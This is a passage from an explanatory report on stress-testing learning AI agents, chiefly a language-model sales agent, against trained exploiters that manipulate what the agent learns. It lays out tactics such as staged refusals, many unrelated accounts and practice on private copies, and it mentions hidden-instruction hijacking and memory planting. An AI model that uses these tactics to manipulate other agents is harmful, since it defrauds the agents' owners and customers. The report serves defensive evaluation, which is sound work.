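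Resetting doesn't reduce the number of strategies to search, and each test of a lifetime-long plan requires playing out the whole lifetime. If a lifetime is 100 matches of 20 rounds, as in DUOS, testing 1,000 plans 50 times each would take 100 million rounds. That takes little compute in a two-action game, but a language-model agent that needed a second per round would take more than three years, although the tester could run many copies at once.

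The copy also shows only how the learner would behave from the saved state. After release, the real learner keeps learning from everyone it deals with, so by the time an exploiter arrives, the learner may have lost a weakness the tester found or developed one the copy never had.

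## What a credible test before deployment would contain

A developer can run the test below on copies of an agent before releasing it. No study described so far includes every part of the test, but most parts appear in at least one.

### The system and the threat model

The test should cover the complete system that customers will deal with, including its memory, filters, update schedule and resets. Suppose a sales agent has fixed weights but keeps notes on each customer. If the tester clears the notes after every conversation, no opponent can teach the agent anything lasting, and it may pass only because of that. A test can also overstate the damage if the owner would review prices every month and undo bad changes, but the test leaves those reviews out.

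The simulated lifetime should last at least as long as the agent keeps what it has learned. If the agent's notes expire after a year, a one-month test will miss an opponent that spends two months preparing the agent. Some runs should also start from copies of the agent that have already dealt with ordinary customers, because an agent that has been learning for six months may react differently from a new one.

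The threat model states what the exploiter can see and do:

| What to specify | Limited exploiter | Powerful exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent's offers and its own payoffs | The agent's update rule, weights and memory |
| Practice | Only on the real agent | On a private copy that it can reset |
| Interactions | A few orders | Every order for a year |
| Identities | One account | Many accounts that appear unrelated |
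| Copies of the agent | One | Several, which may share what they learn |

An exploiter with several accounts can make its failed experiments on one and then use the successful tactic on another. If the agent learns from all its customers together, the exploiter can also use several accounts to make one buyer's tactic look like a market trend.

The test should cover multiple copies of the learner, because a guarantee for one copy can fail when two face the same opponent. Copies may also face each other. Lee and colleagues point out that this will happen often if an algorithm is widely adopted, and they report results for that case separately.

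As suggested for DUOS, the tester should report one score for a powerful exploiter and another for one with only a real customer's access.

### Opponents and controls

Scripted opponents, such as a buyer that refuses every offer for a month and then starts buying, require few resources and are easy to rerun. Testing against a population of programs that the developer didn't use in training shows how the agent handles variety. Neither group is likely to include the opponent that would exploit the agent most, so the tester also needs new exploiters trained against the finished system, as in the protocol for DUOS.

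A tester should train exploiters with several methods, because a single method can miss a weakness that others find. In Lee and colleagues' matching pennies tournament, M-FOS won 0.47 per round from a naive learner, and a version of M-FOS that saw only past moves won 0.40. SHAPER won 0.13, while a version of LOLA that estimated its opponent's policy lost 0.02. A tester who had tried only that version of LOLA would have found no weakness in a learner that could lose almost half a point per round. The tester should also run each method with several random seeds.

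An exploiter that doesn't work properly can make any agent look safe. Lee and colleagues checked the rival methods in their tournament against published results and wrote down nearly all the criteria for passing before running the checks. They left out two methods whose results they couldn't reproduce.

Three controls help to interpret the scores:

- **The same agent with its learning switched off.** The tester trains a new exploiter against it. If this exploiter does just as well, the weakness is probably in the agent's starting policy.
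- **A learner with a known weakness.** If the exploiters can't find it, their failure against the real agent means little.
- **A player that nobody can exploit.** Any apparent gain against it must come from noise or a mistake in the scoring.

### An invented test of a sales agent

The company, agent and results in this example are invented.

A company sells a machine part to repeat customers, who each order at most one part a week. The part costs £60 to make and has a list price of £100. The company's agent, built on a language model, can quote any price from £70 to £100. It keeps notes on each customer, and every month it updates a shared pricing guide using all customers' records. The test lasts 50 weeks. The test buyers value each part at £115, which the agent doesn't know.

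The reference is an ordinary buyer who accepts every offer. The agent's loss is the profit it makes from this buyer minus the profit it makes from an exploiter, and the exploiter's gain is its own earnings minus this buyer's. The Stackelberg value would be useless as a reference here. If a buyer announced that it would never pay more than £70, the agent's best response would be to charge £70 every week. No buyer can do better than that, so no result would count as exploitation.

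The company sets its pass rule in advance. To pass, the 95% interval for the agent's loss to each opponent must stay below a tenth of the agent's profit from an ordinary buyer. The exploiters must also find at least 90% of the possible gain against a learner with a known weakness.

That learner starts at £100 and cuts its price by £10 after every week without a sale, down to £70. It never raises its price. A buyer should therefore do all its refusing at the start:

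| Weeks refused | Price afterwards | Buyer earns over 50 weeks | Gain over an ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £750 | £0 |
| 1 | £90 | £1,225 | £475 |
| 2 | £80 | £1,680 | £930 |
| 3 | £70 | £2,115 | £1,365 |

The unexploitable player always charges £100, so no buyer can earn more than £750 from it.

The company trains one type of exploiter to maximise its earnings over the next three weeks, and two types to maximise them over the whole 50 weeks. It trains each type with three seeds and selects the most damaging one. It then measures the results in 200 new lifetimes per opponent, which avoids the bias from picking the worst of several noisy scores.

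| Opponent | Orders | Average price | Agent's profit | Agent's loss | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyer | 50 | £98 | £1,900 | – | – |
| Worst of 30 held-out programs | 48 | £97 | £1,776 | £124 | £14 |
| Three-week exploiter | 49 | £97 | £1,813 | £87 | £32 |
| 50-week exploiter, evolutionary search | 45 | £90 | £1,350 | £550 | £275 |
| 50-week exploiter, reinforcement learning | 44 | £87 | £1,188 | £712 | £382 |

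The agent's profit has a standard deviation of about £200 between lifetimes, so the 95% interval for each loss is about £39 either way. The agent fails because the lower end of the interval for the strongest exploiter is £673, above the limit of £190. This exploiter turns down six early offers and mentions a cheaper supplier, so the agent notes that the customer may leave and offers it discounts for the rest of the year.

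If the company had tested the agent against only the held-out programs and the three-week exploiter, it would have passed the agent on its losses, because the upper ends of those two intervals, £163 and £126, are both below the limit.

Testing on the learner with the known weakness exposes the problem, because the three-week exploiter finds only £475 of the possible £1,365, or 35%, while the two 50-week exploiters find 95% and 97%. When the learner's price is £100, the three-week exploiter refuses once, because two purchases at £90 would earn it £50 and three at £100 would earn only £45. At £90 it stops refusing, because three purchases at that price would earn £75 and two at £80 would earn only £70.

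A high score on this control shows only that an exploiter can find a simple plan. A better test would add harder cases, such as the three-action game in which the exploiter must spend half the lifetime building a misleading record.

With its learning switched off, the agent earns £1,920 from an ordinary buyer and £1,908 from a new exploiter. The £12 difference is well within the margin of error, so almost all of the £712 loss depends on the agent's learning.

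The company also records how the loss grows with the exploiter's practice:

| Practice lifetimes | Agent's loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | £60 |
| 10,000 | £310 |
| 100,000 | £690 |
| 300,000 | £712 |

The loss has nearly levelled off, so more training of the same kind would probably raise it only slightly, though a different method might still find a larger one. An outsider practising on the real agent would need thousands of year-long accounts to cause a loss above the limit this way. But if other companies can buy the same agent, an exploiter can buy a copy and practise in private.

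Finally, the company removes the exploiter and has 20 ordinary customers deal with the agent for another 50 weeks. They bring in £240 less in total (95% interval £65 to £415) than the customers of a copy that never met the exploiter. The shared pricing guide now contains larger discounts because of the exploiter, so deleting the notes on the exploiter wouldn't undo this harm.

### What the company can claim, and when to test again

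| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An exploiter causes a loss above the limit | An opponent with this access can cost the agent at least this much |
| All losses are below the limit, and the exploiters find the known weakness | Opponents trained in these ways, with this access and budget, did not cause an unacceptable loss |
| All losses are below the limit, but the exploiters miss the known weakness | Nothing about how the agent would fare against a competent exploiter |
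| A new exploiter does as well with learning switched off | The agent has a weakness that doesn't depend on learning |

Passing the test never shows that the agent is unexploitable, because no efficient search can find the worst opponent in every case. The confidence intervals cover only losses to the exploiters that the company trained, so they don't account for exploiters it failed to find.

The company should test again when it changes the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, groups such changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system (such as its tools and prompts), the safeguards, or human oversight. All of them can change how an opponent influences the agent. The company should also test again if the stakes rise, the agent starts keeping memories for longer, or someone discovers a new kind of attack.

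Updates to other people's systems can also matter. In a hypothetical example, CERRE describes a hospital program that scores patients' risk before surgery and a second program that uses the scores to set its alarm thresholds. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but changes what a high score means, so the alarms may get worse even though the second program hasn't changed. A sales agent could have similar problems when its customers' purchasing agents change.

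Ordinary learning can also make the results out of date. A full test after every update would be impractical, but the company could save a copy of the agent each month, run the exploiters from earlier tests against it, and repeat the full test if the agent's loss to them rises. A low loss would be weak reassurance, because an agent may resist familiar exploiters and still lose to new ones, as KataGo did.

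### Alternatives to testing

Freezing the agent prevents anyone from changing its policy, although a language model can still adapt to what it reads within a conversation. The owner gives up the benefits of learning, and any weakness the agent already has remains until the next release. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect agents that adapt after release to have a competitive advantage over those that don't.

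In the invented example, suppose learning brings in an extra £80 from each honest customer, because some of them buy only at a discount. Against the strongest exploiter, the learning agent makes £720 less profit than the frozen one (£1,188 compared with £1,908). Freezing is then more profitable if more than one customer in ten is such an exploiter, ignoring any effect on other customers' prices.

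Slowing the updates may help less than one would expect. If the learner with the known weakness cuts its price by £5 a week instead of £10, a buyer can refuse for six weeks and still gain £1,230, only 10% less than before. Cutting by £1 a week reduces the gain to £306, but an honest customer who can't pay more than £90 then has to wait ten weeks for an acceptable price instead of one, so the seller loses nine more sales, worth £270 in profit.

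**Filtering the updates** means not learning from behaviour that looks manipulative. The filter will sometimes exclude honest customers, and an exploiter that knows the threshold can stay just below it. The tester should therefore train new exploiters with the filter in place.

**Using a rule with a proven bound** avoids the search for the worst opponent, but the bound may be too loose to help. Suppose a seller chooses among four prices from £70 to £100 and uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. After 50 weeks, the worst-case formula given earlier still allows an average swap regret of about £27 a week, when the most the seller can earn is £40. It would take about 35,500 weeks, or 680 years, to bring this down to £1. Even then, the bound wouldn't stop a buyer from holding out for £70, because that is the Stackelberg outcome. Such a rule is better suited to an advertising agent, which may choose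 from a short list of bids thousands of times a day. It would be hard to apply to an agent that negotiates in ordinary language.

The company could limit how much one customer's behaviour affects the shared guide, then train new exploiters to test whether the limit works.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems released before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it isn't obvious whether learned changes would count. The invented sales agent would probably not be high-risk.

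The EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). This covers a hiring program that learns from its own biased decisions, but it doesn't clearly cover an opponent that deliberately teaches an agent to make bad deals. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops under non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes in data rather than attacks.

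Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it mentions data poisoning. This comes closer to covering adaptive adversaries, but a customer who refuses an offer is using the agent as intended, so it's debatable whether that customer is an unauthorised third party. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

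A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, learned changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. (According to a notice on the page, its text doesn't yet include the 2026 amendments.) The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at the first assessment.

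A provider that wants to use this exception therefore has to anticipate how the system will change. Tests with ordinary users could miss changes that only an exploiter would cause, so testing with a trained exploiter as well would help show how far the system can change. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that changes outside its limits could create new risks. A very broad definition would avoid repeated assessments but would give the provider more behaviour to test at the start.

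Much of the detail is still missing. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes uncertainty about when a medical device that keeps learning needs a new assessment. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard on quality management as published and the one on risk management as still in development. The comment period for a draft on accuracy and robustness, listed in Serbia as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, closed in January 2026.

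The Act also relies on monitoring after release. A recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer calls this key to addressing the risks of systems that continue to learn. But like the audits of sales records described earlier, monitoring covers only the opponents the system meets.

Official evaluators and AI companies have mostly addressed other risks. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute described tests of agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take control of an agent. It advised testers to adapt their attacks to each system and to count repeated attempts, but it didn't test whether an attacker could gradually change what an agent learned. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 focused on dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons.

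Hammond and colleagues come closest to recommending a test like the one above. They criticise the practice of developing and testing AI systems in isolation when those systems will soon interact. Their suggested research directions include evaluation against diverse co-players, adversarial testing with several agents, and regulation of adaptive multi-agent systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, also calls for evaluations and sandboxes that cover adversarial influence, but neither set of recommendations is binding.

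None of the provisions and frameworks described here requires a developer to train an opponent that takes the agent's learning into account. A company could still use such a test as evidence of robustness under Article 15.

### Whether the test is worth the cost

The full test can be expensive. In the invented example, training one exploiter takes 300,000 practice lifetimes of 50 quotes each, or 15 million quotes. At a tenth of a penny per quote, that costs £15,000, so two 50-week methods with three seeds each cost £90,000. If the test leads to a fix that prevents a loss of £712 per exploiting customer, the company recovers that cost after the fix stops about 126 of them. A company with 200 customers should probably freeze the agent or limit its discounts instead. One with 100,000 customers would recover the cost if about one in 800 was an exploiter.

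Showing that an agent fails the test can cost much less than showing that it passes. After 10,000 practice lifetimes, at a cost of £500, the exploiter already causes a loss of £310, well above the limit. The company can stop there, fix the agent and start again. It needs the full budget only when the cheaper exploiters fail to push the loss above the limit. It could also train exploiters on an imitation of the agent that costs less to run, and use the real agent only to confirm the results, as Dezfouli and colleagues did with people. An exploiter trained this way may be weaker, so a low loss would be less reassuring.

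Another objection is that the test is artificial. Real customers can't practise 300,000 times, and the companies that Microsoft caught planting memories in AI assistants used simple, fixed prompts. Scripted opponents may be enough to represent that kind of threat.

But once one person finds an exploit, others can copy it, as a human player did with the attack on KataGo. In the invented example, turning down six offers and mentioning a cheaper supplier would take no technical skill. The amount of practice needed to discover a tactic is therefore a poor guide to how many people could eventually use it.

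The objection is stronger against the simulation itself. A simulated buyer never runs out of stock, worries about its reputation or gets a better offer from a competitor, and any of these could keep a real buyer from refusing for six weeks. The company can include these pressures in the simulation if it can estimate them. Otherwise, it could have employees try the exploiter's strategy on the real agent in a small trial, with a cap on the discounts the agent can give.
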